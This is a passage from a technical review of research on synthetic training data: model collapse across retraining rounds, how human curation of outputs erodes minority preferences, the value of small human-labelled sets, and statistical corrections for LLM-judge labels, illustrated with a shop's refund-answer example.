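Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, are quite different from language models, but an experiment with them shows how errors fade. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) retrained a diffusion model for 20 generations on artificial data, drawing 10%, 50% or 90% of each training set afresh from the real distribution. At 10%, the output gradually spread out and lost its structure. At 50% it spread moderately, and at 90% it stayed stable. As the 10% case shows, a failing chain does not always become narrower the way the bell curve does.

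Their theory applies when the error added in each round is small. If the fresh share is α, the effect of an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). After ten rounds, about 12% of the effect remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%. These benefits depend on new real data in every round, and repeatedly reusing one old human dataset does not meet that condition.

### Losses that overall scores miss

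Accumulation can keep a model's overall error low while details disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces from later models still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include smaller details such as glasses.

Counting the examples in a category may not reveal the problem either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on real pictures of clothing mixed with altered versions of its own output. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, the rare category in this test, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The alterations had led the classifier to label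 images of other items as bags, while making real-looking bags less common. A shop that counted answers labelled "gift refund" could miss the same kind of change in their content.

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different check that needs only the model's outputs. The check converts them to embeddings and calculates a number that falls sharply when the outputs become too similar. This could give early warning of lost variety, but it wouldn't detect a model that gives the wrong refund time in many different ways.

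Labels can lose information in the same way as text. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied chains in which each model labels the data for the next. Many statistical pipelines discard inputs that seem unrelated to the labels before fitting a final model. Zhang and Chen tested this screening step on a biological dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. As model-made labels drifted from the real ones, the step kept different genes. Final models then performed worse, even when they trained on the real labels, because the useful genes had already been discarded.

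Keeping real labels on a fixed share of the examples reduced the problem. Accumulating data can avoid it, but only if the pooled labels still rank the useful inputs above the others. A developer who plans to restore human labels at the end of a pipeline should therefore check which inputs earlier steps discarded based on model labels.

### How far do the experiments resemble real pipelines?

Most of the language models in these chains had no more than 125 million parameters, and each one trained on whatever its predecessor generated. Commercial developers use far larger models, combine several sources and filter the output. They also tend to generate data with newer and better models, while a typical experiment uses the same model design every round. Live Science reports that no deployed system has suffered model collapse, although the gradual loss of rare cases would be hard to see from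 outside.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic for pre-training, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They expect real and synthetic text to accumulate and overall error to stay under control, but they also expect models to lose some rare cases. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are partly defending their own result. They also say that in a simple model of collapse, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, where only one outcome remains. However, a rare case can disappear in the first round.

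The argument about the internet does not apply to a fine-tuning dataset that a developer regenerates. The developer replaces data by overwriting "14 days" with "about a week", or by using DeepSeek R1's answers instead of those OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote. Developers who keep the original file can go back to it, but the next model does not learn from it unless they include it in training.

Keeping both versions in the training set would not fully solve the refund problem either. In the regression example, each model learns from the real data before it labels anything, so its labels retain some of that information. But the model that rewrites the refund answer has never learned the shop's policy. Each rewrite could add another "about a week" to the dataset, leaving the reviewer's "14 days" increasingly outnumbered. A filter that checks answers against the policy would stop this, while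 one that selects only for a friendly tone could make it worse.

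## Does human selection among model outputs preserve what people want?

In many real pipelines, people pick the outputs they like, but most experiments on model collapse leave out this step. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and the user can enlarge a favourite. The JourneyDB dataset contains only the images that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from their choices. If people then choose among that model's images, the next model learns from a second round of choices.

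Selection in this loop can raise average approval without preserving the spread of human views. People may like the outputs of later models more even though a style that 40% of people prefer no longer makes up about 40% of the output.

### How a 60:40 preference becomes unanimous

Suppose a shop's support model writes brief answers half the time and detailed answers the other half. Customers compare two random answers to the same question, and when one is brief and the other detailed, they choose the brief one 60% of the time. The developers train the next model on the chosen answers, and it writes brief and detailed answers in the same proportions as its training set.

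If p is the share of brief answers, a pair contains two brief answers with probability p² and one of each style with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of brief answers among the winners is therefore:

p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p²

The share rises from 50% to 55% and then to 60%, which matches the preference of the model's customers. It then keeps rising towards 100%, because each round applies the same preference to answers that already reflect it. A majority vote over labels also erases a 40% minority, but in one step.

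The effect on customers depends on what the 60% means. If 60% of customers always prefer brief answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones, the loop has these results:

| Round | Share of brief answers | How often an average customer gets their preferred style | How often a customer who prefers detail gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 40% |
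| 5 | 74% | 55% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 99% | 60% | 1% |

Average approval rises by ten percentage points, but approval among customers who prefer detail falls almost to zero, even though every choice in the loop reflects a real person's honest preference.

Selection doesn't protect accuracy either. If customers choose "about a week" over the reviewer's correction, "14 days", 60% of the time because it promises an earlier refund, selection removes the correction by the same arithmetic.

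### Selection as preference optimisation

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that all users share one fixed reward function, r. A user shown K candidates picks one, and each candidate's chance of being picked is proportional to e^r. For two candidates, this is the reward-model formula given earlier. They also assume that the next model reproduces the selected outputs exactly, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the first model sometimes produces outputs with rewards close to that limit.

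Under these assumptions, the average of e^r rises to its maximum and the variance of e^r falls to zero. The gain in each round is at least proportional to this variance, so improvement slows as the outputs become more alike.

The loop therefore has much the same effect as RLHF, although nobody trains a reward model or keeps the rejected outputs. When K is very large, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. If all the shop's customers lean 60:40 towards brief answers and choose from a very large number of candidates, the ratio of brief to detailed answers grows by half each round. The brief share reaches 98% after ten rounds, compared with 89% when customers choose between two answers.

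In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions in which the first model produced them. Two answers that tie for the highest reward can both remain, but one that users like slightly less disappears. The proof therefore supports the claim about average approval but contradicts the claim about the spread of views.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with an image classifier making the choices instead of people. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and the classifier's scores determined which 2,500 to keep. When the score was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

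In a second test, each image's score was the classifier's confidence, regardless of the image's class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A developer who selects for a neutral-sounding quality such as clarity could make some subjects rarer in the same way.

### What retained human data changes

Suppose that a fifth of each training set in the shop example consists of original human answers, 60% of them brief. The next share of brief answers is then:

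0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (1.2p − 0.2p²)

This settles at 75%, whatever the starting share. Detailed answers survive, but they make up 25% of the output instead of the 40% in the human data. Without selection the share would settle at 60% on average, so selection accounts for all of the difference. Other amounts of human data give these results:

| Human data in each training set | Long-run share of brief answers |
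|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 61% |

A small amount of human data prevents the minority style from disappearing, but keeping that style near its original share takes a large amount. If the people who wrote the original answers had an unusually strong preference for short answers, the retained data would preserve that bias too.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that real data limits how far the model can move from the real distribution, provided that selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of outputs users choose among. That is less than half when users compare pairs and less than a quarter when they choose among four images. The condition is not necessary, since the shop's model settles even when selected answers make up 80% of its training data. In the confidence test, when about two-thirds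 of the training data was real, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### When people have different tastes

The shop's 60% could mean that every customer slightly prefers brief answers, or that customers fall into two groups with strong, opposite preferences. With pairs of candidates, both cases follow the same formula and detailed answers disappear, but the outcomes differ when there are more candidates.

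If all customers have the same slight preference for brief answers, offering more candidates only makes brief answers take over faster. But if 40% of customers always pick a detailed answer when they see one, offering more candidates makes them more likely to see one. The share of brief answers then settles at 80% with three candidates, 68% with four and just over 60% with ten.

When a style is very rare, a set of K candidates is about K times as likely to contain it as a single answer is. So if there are two groups with firm tastes, the rare style grows only if K times its supporters' share of the choices is greater than one. A 40% minority needs at least three candidates, and a 10% minority needs more than ten. A site that offers four images would preserve a style only if more than a quarter of its users preferred it.

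*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses selection from very large sets of candidates, where each selection uses one of two reward functions, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If the two functions favour clearly different outputs, and outputs that neither strongly favours keep becoming rarer, the generative model settles into a mixture, even without any real data. Outputs favoured by the first function make up a share close to q.

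How close the long-run share is to the preference q depends on leakage, the researchers' term for one group also giving some approval to the other group's favourites. If the leakage, κ, is the same in both directions, the long-run share lies between (q − κ)/(1 − κ) and q/(1 − κ). For a 40% preference and a leakage of 0.1, the range is 33% to 44%. If the leakage is as large as q, the lower limit is zero, so the result no longer guarantees that the preference survives.

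This preserves diversity between groups but not necessarily within them. Each group's choices still concentrate on its favourites, so customers who like detail could end up with one kind of detailed answer. The range of a group's favourites stays the same only if the group likes them all equally. An answer that few people choose can disappear even if nobody objects to it.

Falahati and colleagues also show that, when leakage is negligible, the mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing a benefit between parties with unequal weights. Each group's gain is how much better off it is than if the model served only the other group. For the shop, the solution maximises p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, which is highest at p = 60%, whereas average approval is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 100%. The mixed model gives customers their preferred style 52% of the time on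 average, compared with 60% for a model that writes only brief answers. In this example, preserving the spread of views lowers average approval by eight percentage points.

The result also requires each choice to follow one group's taste. If the shop trains a single reward model on everyone's votes, that model scores brief answers higher. If the shop then picks the top-scoring answer out of every ten, about 99.9% of the selected answers would be brief in the first round. Selecting by a pooled score can therefore remove a minority style that people's individual choices would have kept.

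Even when people make the choices, the mixture reflects those people rather than the public. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human ratings of generated images. According to its documentation, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Developers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to filter the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, which contain generated images.

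The experiments support the theory only partly. Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with two to five simulated preferences, each for one class of image, and measured the variety of classes by entropy. Converted into an equivalent number of equally common classes, their results are:

| How often each preference applied | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| One preference, 100% | 1.0 |
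| Two preferences, 30% and 70% | 1.0 |
| Two preferences, 40% and 60% | 2.2 |
| Two preferences, 50% each | 3.0 |
| Five preferences, 20% each | 5.4 |

A mixture of two classes in the proportions 30:70 would score 1.8, so the 30% preference had almost no lasting effect. A small number of candidates could explain this, since with three, the rule above predicts that a 40% preference survives and a 30% one disappears. Errors in retraining could also have removed the rarer class. Image quality improved as the researchers added preferences, partly because each new preference was for another class from a dataset where all ten are equally common.

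Similar preferences can also merge. In a simulation with points on a plane, the model kept two clusters when the groups' favourite points were far apart. When the distance fell to about two units, its outputs converged on a compromise between them. In a test with GPT-2, a small language model, two simulated groups preferred texts of different lengths, and the generated lengths stayed more varied when the preferred lengths were further apart.

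### When tastes follow the model

Users' preferences may also change as they get used to a model's output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this to the theory by assuming that, after each round, users' shared preference moves part of the way towards the new model's average output. The assumption has some support from earlier research they cite, in which a biased writing assistant shifted its users' opinions.

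With no real data in the training set, any output can become the only one the model produces if it starts with a large enough advantage. Users then come to prefer that output, so their high approval at the end of the loop doesn't show that the model gave them what they originally wanted.

In the image experiment, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats drove the model towards cats instead. These results don't show that changing tastes mattered much, because a single preferred class would also take over if tastes stayed fixed, and changing how fast users adapted did not alter the overall pattern.

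When real images made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal whichever preference the users started with. Wei and colleagues also proved that enough real data leads to the same outcome from any starting point, but at the image experiment's settings, the proof requires selected outputs to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. They acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof for realistic amounts of real data.

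Both the number of real images and the choice of images affected the results. The researchers wanted four classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) to each keep at least 8% of the output. When half of each training set was real images spread evenly across the classes, all four fell short, with shares between 5.9% and 7.7%. A mixture designed to protect them kept their shares between 8.4% and 11.3%, although real images made up only a third of the training set. This mixture cost about 7% more under the researchers' invented prices, which made images of the protected classes expensive to collect.

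### When models learn from each other

A developer may also train on outputs that another model's users selected. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other model's outputs. People select some of these outputs, and each model has its own users with their own preferences. If the share of real data is high enough, both models eventually stop changing. The researchers calculated how a model's average approval at that point responds when developers add more selected data:

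rate of change in approval = g · Sc / (1 − λ)

Here λ is the share of selected data, and c is the direction in which that data pushes the model. S describes how the push changes as the two models react to each other, and g is the direction that raises approval fastest. The dot product measures how closely two directions align. If Sc points against g, adding more human-selected data lowers approval.

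This can happen because the selected data includes choices by the other model's users, who want something different. It can also happen when the choices push the model in the right direction at first, but the other model's reaction reverses the effect. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a model that writes captions and a model that draws images from them. The selected captions initially raise approval by one unit, but the calculated final effect is a fall of half a unit. With these numbers, however, the models' changes grow each round, so the models would never reach the point for which the researchers calculated the fall.

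A reversal is still possible when the models do settle. In a separate simulation, more selection for one model raised that model's approval at every strength of interaction. When the interaction was strong, the added selection lowered the other model's approval, even though it initially pushed that model in a helpful direction.

The researchers then trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for simulated users who liked warm colours and one for simulated users who liked cool colours. They added 2,000 selected images to the 8,000 in each of the warm model's training sets. This raised the warm model's approval when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share. The addition also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, but it did so in the settings where approval rose too, so this reduction alone cannot explain the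 fall.

A likely reason is that some of the added images reflected the tastes of the cool model's users. A dataset might correctly label all of these images as human-selected, but a developer would also need to know who selected them and what those people were looking for.

Selected data can also be for the wrong task. In another test, one small language model summarised long articles, another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but it improved on the kind of text the other normally handled.

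Some selectors may want to mislead the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers influenced which images went into the next training set. Adding real images moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them was not enough to protect the model.

All of these experiments used classifiers or mathematical reward functions to simulate people's choices. They show what repeated selection does to a known preference, but not how consistent real users are or how quickly their tastes change. A developer could test this with real users by setting aside a group who never see the model's output between rounds and asking them to compare each new model with the first. Reporting the results separately for people with different initial preferences would reveal any loss that the average hides.

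## How many human labels are enough, and which ones are worth collecting?

Developers who retrain a model many times need new human data in every round. For a single fine-tuning run, a developer who can afford thousands of synthetic examples but only a few hundred human ones needs to know whether the human ones will make a difference, and which examples people should label.

### Replacing human examples step by step

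In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested this on eight datasets. Four are for fact verification, in which a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and four are for answering questions about a passage. For each human example, GPT-3.5-Turbo read the same source text and wrote a new claim with a label, or a new question with an answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on training sets of a fixed size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones. They tested every model on human examples.

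On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples cost little, while replacing the last 10% cost much more. The question-answering scores below use BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
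| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Ashok and May then tested the effect of the last few per cent of human data, using training sets of 5,000 examples with 0, 125 or 250 human ones. They ran the test three times on each question-answering dataset. Including 125 human examples raised the BLEU score in all 12 comparisons, by 1.8 to 27.1 points. Including 250 gave a higher score than 125 in only seven of the 12. The pattern also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic data. The benefit was less consistent with training sets of 1,000 examples, 25 of them human.

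Even the fully synthetic sets depended on human work. Each prompt showed GPT-3.5-Turbo three random examples from the human training set. The researchers also told the model which label each claim should have, because otherwise about 90% of the claims it generated were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human data. A developer with no human examples would have neither advantage.

### What the first human examples teach

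The first human examples may mainly teach a model the conventions of a dataset, such as how long an answer should be. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote longer questions and answers than people did. On CoQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 36.2% to 13.6% when the last human examples were removed. But one of two looser measures, which check whether the answer contains the reference or the reverse, stayed at 58.2%, so some of the drop may reflect the form of the answers rather than their content.

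Another experiment supports this explanation. When Ashok and May trained fact-verification models on some datasets and tested them on a different one, accuracy fell steadily as the synthetic share grew. It fell only 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points between 75% and 100% synthetic. They did not test 90%, but a large drop between 90% and 100% would still have shown up. A few human examples seem to help most when they come from the same task as the test. The shop in the refund case would probably gain more from 125 answers by its own reviewers than from 125 in a public dataset.

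A model can score well on a test even if individual human corrections have been lost. If only one of 5,000 original examples gives the correct refund time, a random sample of 125 has a 2.5% chance of including it. Without that example, the model could recover most of its score and still wrongly tell customers that refunds take "about a week".

Other measures show damage from much smaller shares of synthetic data. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) also kept the dataset size fixed and found that replacing 10% of the real data with synthetic data raised the model's test loss. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the right output, so it can rise before the model makes more mistakes.

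Training on a small human dataset alone can also make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on human preferences between summaries, its win rate fell from 41% without this training to 20% with 230 examples, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover. The 125 examples in Ashok and May's experiment helped, but they were added to thousands of synthetic ones.

The generators in that experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may imitate a dataset's conventions better. The comparison by Banerjee and colleagues is more recent, but it used preference data and a generator with only 8 billion parameters, so it did not repeat that test. They leave open whether a small amount of carefully chosen human data could improve on the best results from synthetic data alone.

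### What 200 human examples are worth

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples would give the same benefit as 200 human ones. They trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = a + b × ln(number of synthetic examples)

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score, and used the curve to find how large a purely synthetic set would need to be to match it. Repeating this from several starting sizes gave a range of estimates for each dataset. Dividing an estimate by 200 gives a break-even price ratio. If the price of a human example divided by the price of a synthetic one is below that ratio, human examples are the cheaper way to get the improvement.

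| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples needed, median | Extra synthetic examples needed, mean | Break-even ratio, median | Break-even ratio, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 16,905 | 17,671 | 85 | 88 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 17,333 | 30 | 87 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 281,951 | 185 | 1,410 |
| FEVER | 237 | 1,155 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

The paper states this condition backwards. It recommends human annotation for WANLI if a synthetic example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one, but the condition should be that a human example costs up to 73 times as much as a synthetic one. The figure of 73 also doesn't match the paper's own average, which gives 88.

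Whether human or synthetic examples are cheaper depends heavily on prices. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimated prices, a human preference example costs about 127 or 67 times as much as a synthetic one, depending on the task. The 200 human examples would cost $260, and the 17,671 synthetic examples for WANLI would cost $180 or $343. Using the medians, human examples would be clearly cheaper only for FairyTaleQA. At the 2023 price ratio of about 11 to 1, they would have been cheaper for three of the four datasets. These prices are for preference labels, and writing a claim or a question with an answer may cost more or less.

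The average of 281,951 for FairyTaleQA is not a realistic target for how much data to obtain, because it is very sensitive to measurement error. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the data adds the same number of points to the score. If each doubling adds half a point, matching a gain of four points takes 256 times as much data, and matching a gain of five points takes 1,024 times as much. An error of one point here changes the answer fourfold, and the scores of fully synthetic FairyTaleQA models differed by more than three points between runs. This sensitivity helps explain why the mean is almost eight times the median.

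The curve is also based on the assumption that more synthetic data always helps. In the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, the benefit levelled off within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and the helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo 3 7B, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. If the same happened on FairyTaleQA, perhaps no amount of synthetic data would match the human examples, an interpretation Ashok and May also suggest. On FEVER, performance had nearly stopped improving with either kind of data, so some of the estimates there were negative.

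### Subjective tasks and checkable answers

In Ashok and May's tasks, a source text largely settles the answer. Synthetic data tends to do worse when the answer depends on personal judgement. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write texts and labels for ten tasks. They trained small classifiers on this data and compared them with classifiers trained on the same number of real examples. In a second version, GPT-3.5-Turbo saw a few real examples before writing each text. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, BERT, on five of the tasks:

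| Task | Real data | Synthetic data | Synthetic data written with real examples as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Spam messages | 98.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 73.9% | 63.6% | 81.9% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 90.3% | 51.2% | 64.8% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 61.7% | 87.0% |

Crowd workers ranked news topics and spam among the more objective tasks, and irony, sarcasm and humour among the more subjective ones. Within most tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic data also did better on texts whose labels people agreed on. The synthetic texts were less varied, especially for the subjective tasks.

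However, subjectivity may not explain the whole loss. When Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to label the humour and sarcasm texts, the workers agreed barely more often than chance. Yet after training on real data, BERT matched the official labels 97.0% of the time for humour and 90.3% for sarcasm. The real texts probably contain other clues to their labels, such as the style of the websites they came from, and synthetic texts may lack those clues. Irony in tweets is also an exception, since training on synthetic data guided by real examples gave better results than training on the real data.

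Human demonstrations can add very little when a strong model can work out the answer. In *Synthetic Data RL*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write practice questions from a task description. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they used the most common answer as the correct one. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 questions that it could solve only some of the time. The trained model solved 91.7% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Adding 100 human demonstrations raised this to 92.1%, about five more correct answers out of 1,320.

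Before replacing human labels with a model's, a developer should check whether the model has the information that the annotators used. A mathematics question contains the information needed to answer it, so voting over several of the model's attempts can remove some mistakes. But if a customer asks how long a refund takes, and the answer appears only in the shop's policy, voting won't help a model that hasn't seen the policy.

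### Sending difficult items to people

If a developer can afford human labels for only part of a dataset, which items people label may matter as much as how many. *CoAnnotating*, a 2023 paper that Banerjee and colleagues cite, routed items to either people or a model based on the model's uncertainty.

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues routed each preference pair to either human or AI annotators. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chose a mixture with a high predicted score. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

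Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, route pairs by the gap between two reward scores. The method has these steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the preference pairs.
2. The developers train a reward model on those labels and use it to score both answers in each pair.
3. They subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right, and a gap near or below zero suggests that it is doubtful or wrong.
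4. People label some of the doubtful pairs. If the gap is strongly negative, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, then repeat the process.

On HH-RLHF, the method raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs, or about 9,700. On TL;DR, a set of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. With 6% of pairs labeled by humans, each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

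The researchers also used the labels to train language models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a fine-tuned starting model. The models won these shares of the comparisons:

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with routed pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
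| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs humans label was not enough by itself. The method also includes each human label four times in the training set and leaves out many doubtful AI labels. When Xu and colleagues removed both steps, the AI labels outweighed the human ones, and five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%.

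The researchers collected no new human labels for this experiment. They trained a reward model on existing human labels, reversed every label the model disagreed with (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the altered labels as the true human labels. This probably removed some real mistakes, since training on the altered labels gave better win rates. But it may also have removed legitimate minority preferences, and it made the labels easier for a reward model to predict. The reported gains could therefore be larger than a developer would get from real annotators.

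### Mistakes the model makes confidently

Routing uncertain cases to people relies on the model being less sure when it is wrong. Suppose a model labels 10,000 refund answers. It is confident in 9,000 labels, of which 5% are wrong, and unsure of the other 1,000, of which 40% are wrong. If people relabel every unsure case correctly, they fix 400 mistakes, but 450 remain among the confident labels, which nobody has checked.

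A second model does not necessarily catch the errors that a large model misses in its own labels. *CrowdAgent* (2025), a system that divides labelling between a large model, a small model and people, starts from the observation that large models often cannot detect their own errors. It trains the small model on the large model's labels and treats examples that the small model learns easily as more likely to be correct. This can expose isolated mistakes, but if the large model makes the same mistake every time, the small model may learn it as a rule.

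The reward model in RLTHF has the same weakness, because it first learns from GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o consistently prefers answers that promise a refund in "about a week", the reward model will learn to score them highly. These mislabeled pairs will then have large positive gaps and look reliable. If GPT-4o correctly prefers "14 days" in a few other pairs, those labels may have strongly negative gaps, and the method could reverse them automatically.

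Xu and colleagues check some of the confident labels with people, but less than 0.1% of the data, which is at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. A sample that size would show if GPT-4o had badly misunderstood the task, but it is too small to measure a mistake that affects 1% of the pairs, since it would contain only one or two of them.

Developers therefore need a random sample of human labels as well as the routed ones. In the refund example, a random 300 of the 9,000 confident labels would contain about 15 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Estimating it to within one point would take roughly 1,800 labels for a very large dataset and somewhat fewer for this one. A developer who wants an equally precise figure for gift refunds needs a separate sample of those answers.

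Annotators should label this random sample without seeing the model's answers, to avoid the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured. Developers should also keep it separate from the routed items, which are harder than average and would make the model look worse than it is. The sample can later help correct bias in the model's other labels.

Random sampling works best for common mistakes. A random sample of 300 labels has a 95% chance of including an example of a mistake that affects 1% of labels, but only a 26% chance for one that affects 0.1%. Once a reviewer has found a rare error, keeping the correction as a permanent test is more reliable than hoping a new sample will include the error.

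## How can a small human-labelled set correct a large model-labelled one?

Suppose an LLM judge compares answers in two styles, A and B, for 100,000 questions and prefers A in 70% of cases. People compare the answers to another 500 questions from the same source and prefer A in 61%. If the developer pools all the labels, A's share is 69.96%, so the human labels lower it by only about 0.04 percentage points.

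Giving the human labels more weight does not solve this. Xu and colleagues included each human label four times in their training sets. Doing the same here would lower A's share only to 69.8%. If each human label counted 200 times, the two sources would have equal weight and the share would be 65.5%, which matches neither the judge's labels nor the human ones. The pooled share reaches 61% only if the judge's labels are given no weight.

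The human labels are more useful for measuring the judge's error, which the developer can then subtract. To measure it, the developer must also have the judge label the 500 questions that people have labelled, which takes little extra work.

### Subtracting the average error

Count each label as 1 for style A and 0 for style B. On any set of questions, the average human label equals the average judge label minus the average gap between the two. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, estimates these two parts from different data:

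estimate = average judge label on the large set − average of (judge label − human label) on the questions with both

If the judge prefers A on 69% of the 500 questions and people prefer it on 61%, the average gap is 8 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 70% on the large set gives an estimate of 62%. This is one point above people's 61% because the judge preferred A slightly less often on the 500 questions than on the large set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few questions where A does well.

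The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and people disagree. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(variance of the judge's labels / N + variance of the gap / n)

Here N is the size of the large set and n is the number of questions with both labels. If the judge and people disagree on 100 of the 500 questions (20%), with the judge choosing A and people choosing B on 70 and the reverse on 30, the standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points from the human labels alone. If they disagree on only 10%, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. The 100,000 judge labels contribute almost nothing to these errors, so having the judge label another million questions would hardly help.

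### How much a poor judge is worth

The subtraction removes the judge's bias even if the judge is bad, but it may add more noise than it removes. In this example, the corrected estimate is less precise than the average of the 500 human labels once the judge disagrees with people on more than about 24% of questions. Real judges can disagree more often than that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o matched people's choices 67.7% of the time on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences, so it disagreed with them about 32% of the time.

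Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average judge label on the large set − average judge label on the small set)

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. For an average, the best value is:

λ = covariance of the human and judge labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's labels)

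The covariance measures how closely the two sets of labels move together, so a judge that rarely matches people gets little weight. At 20% disagreement, λ is 0.60 and the estimate is 61.6%. The table keeps the 8-point gap and shows the effect of different disagreement rates on the standard error, which is 2.2 points for the human labels alone:

| Disagreement between judge and people | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, tuned correction | Human labels needed for the tuned precision without a judge |
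|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 points | 1.3 points | 1,340 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 740 |
| 32% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 550 |

The judge's 100,000 labels are therefore worth about 840 extra human labels in the best of these cases and about 50 in the worst. A developer who already has the judge's labels gets this gain almost free, but the gain would seldom justify collecting them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On 1.36 million galaxy images, the classifier was so accurate that tuning made almost no difference, and the plain and tuned corrections were both far more precise than human labels alone. On 1,596 observations of deforestation in the Amazon, the plain correction did worse than human labels alone when most of the observations were labelled, while the tuned correction did better than both. Their guarantee that tuning never does worse applies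 to large samples. With a few dozen human labels, the estimate of λ is unreliable.

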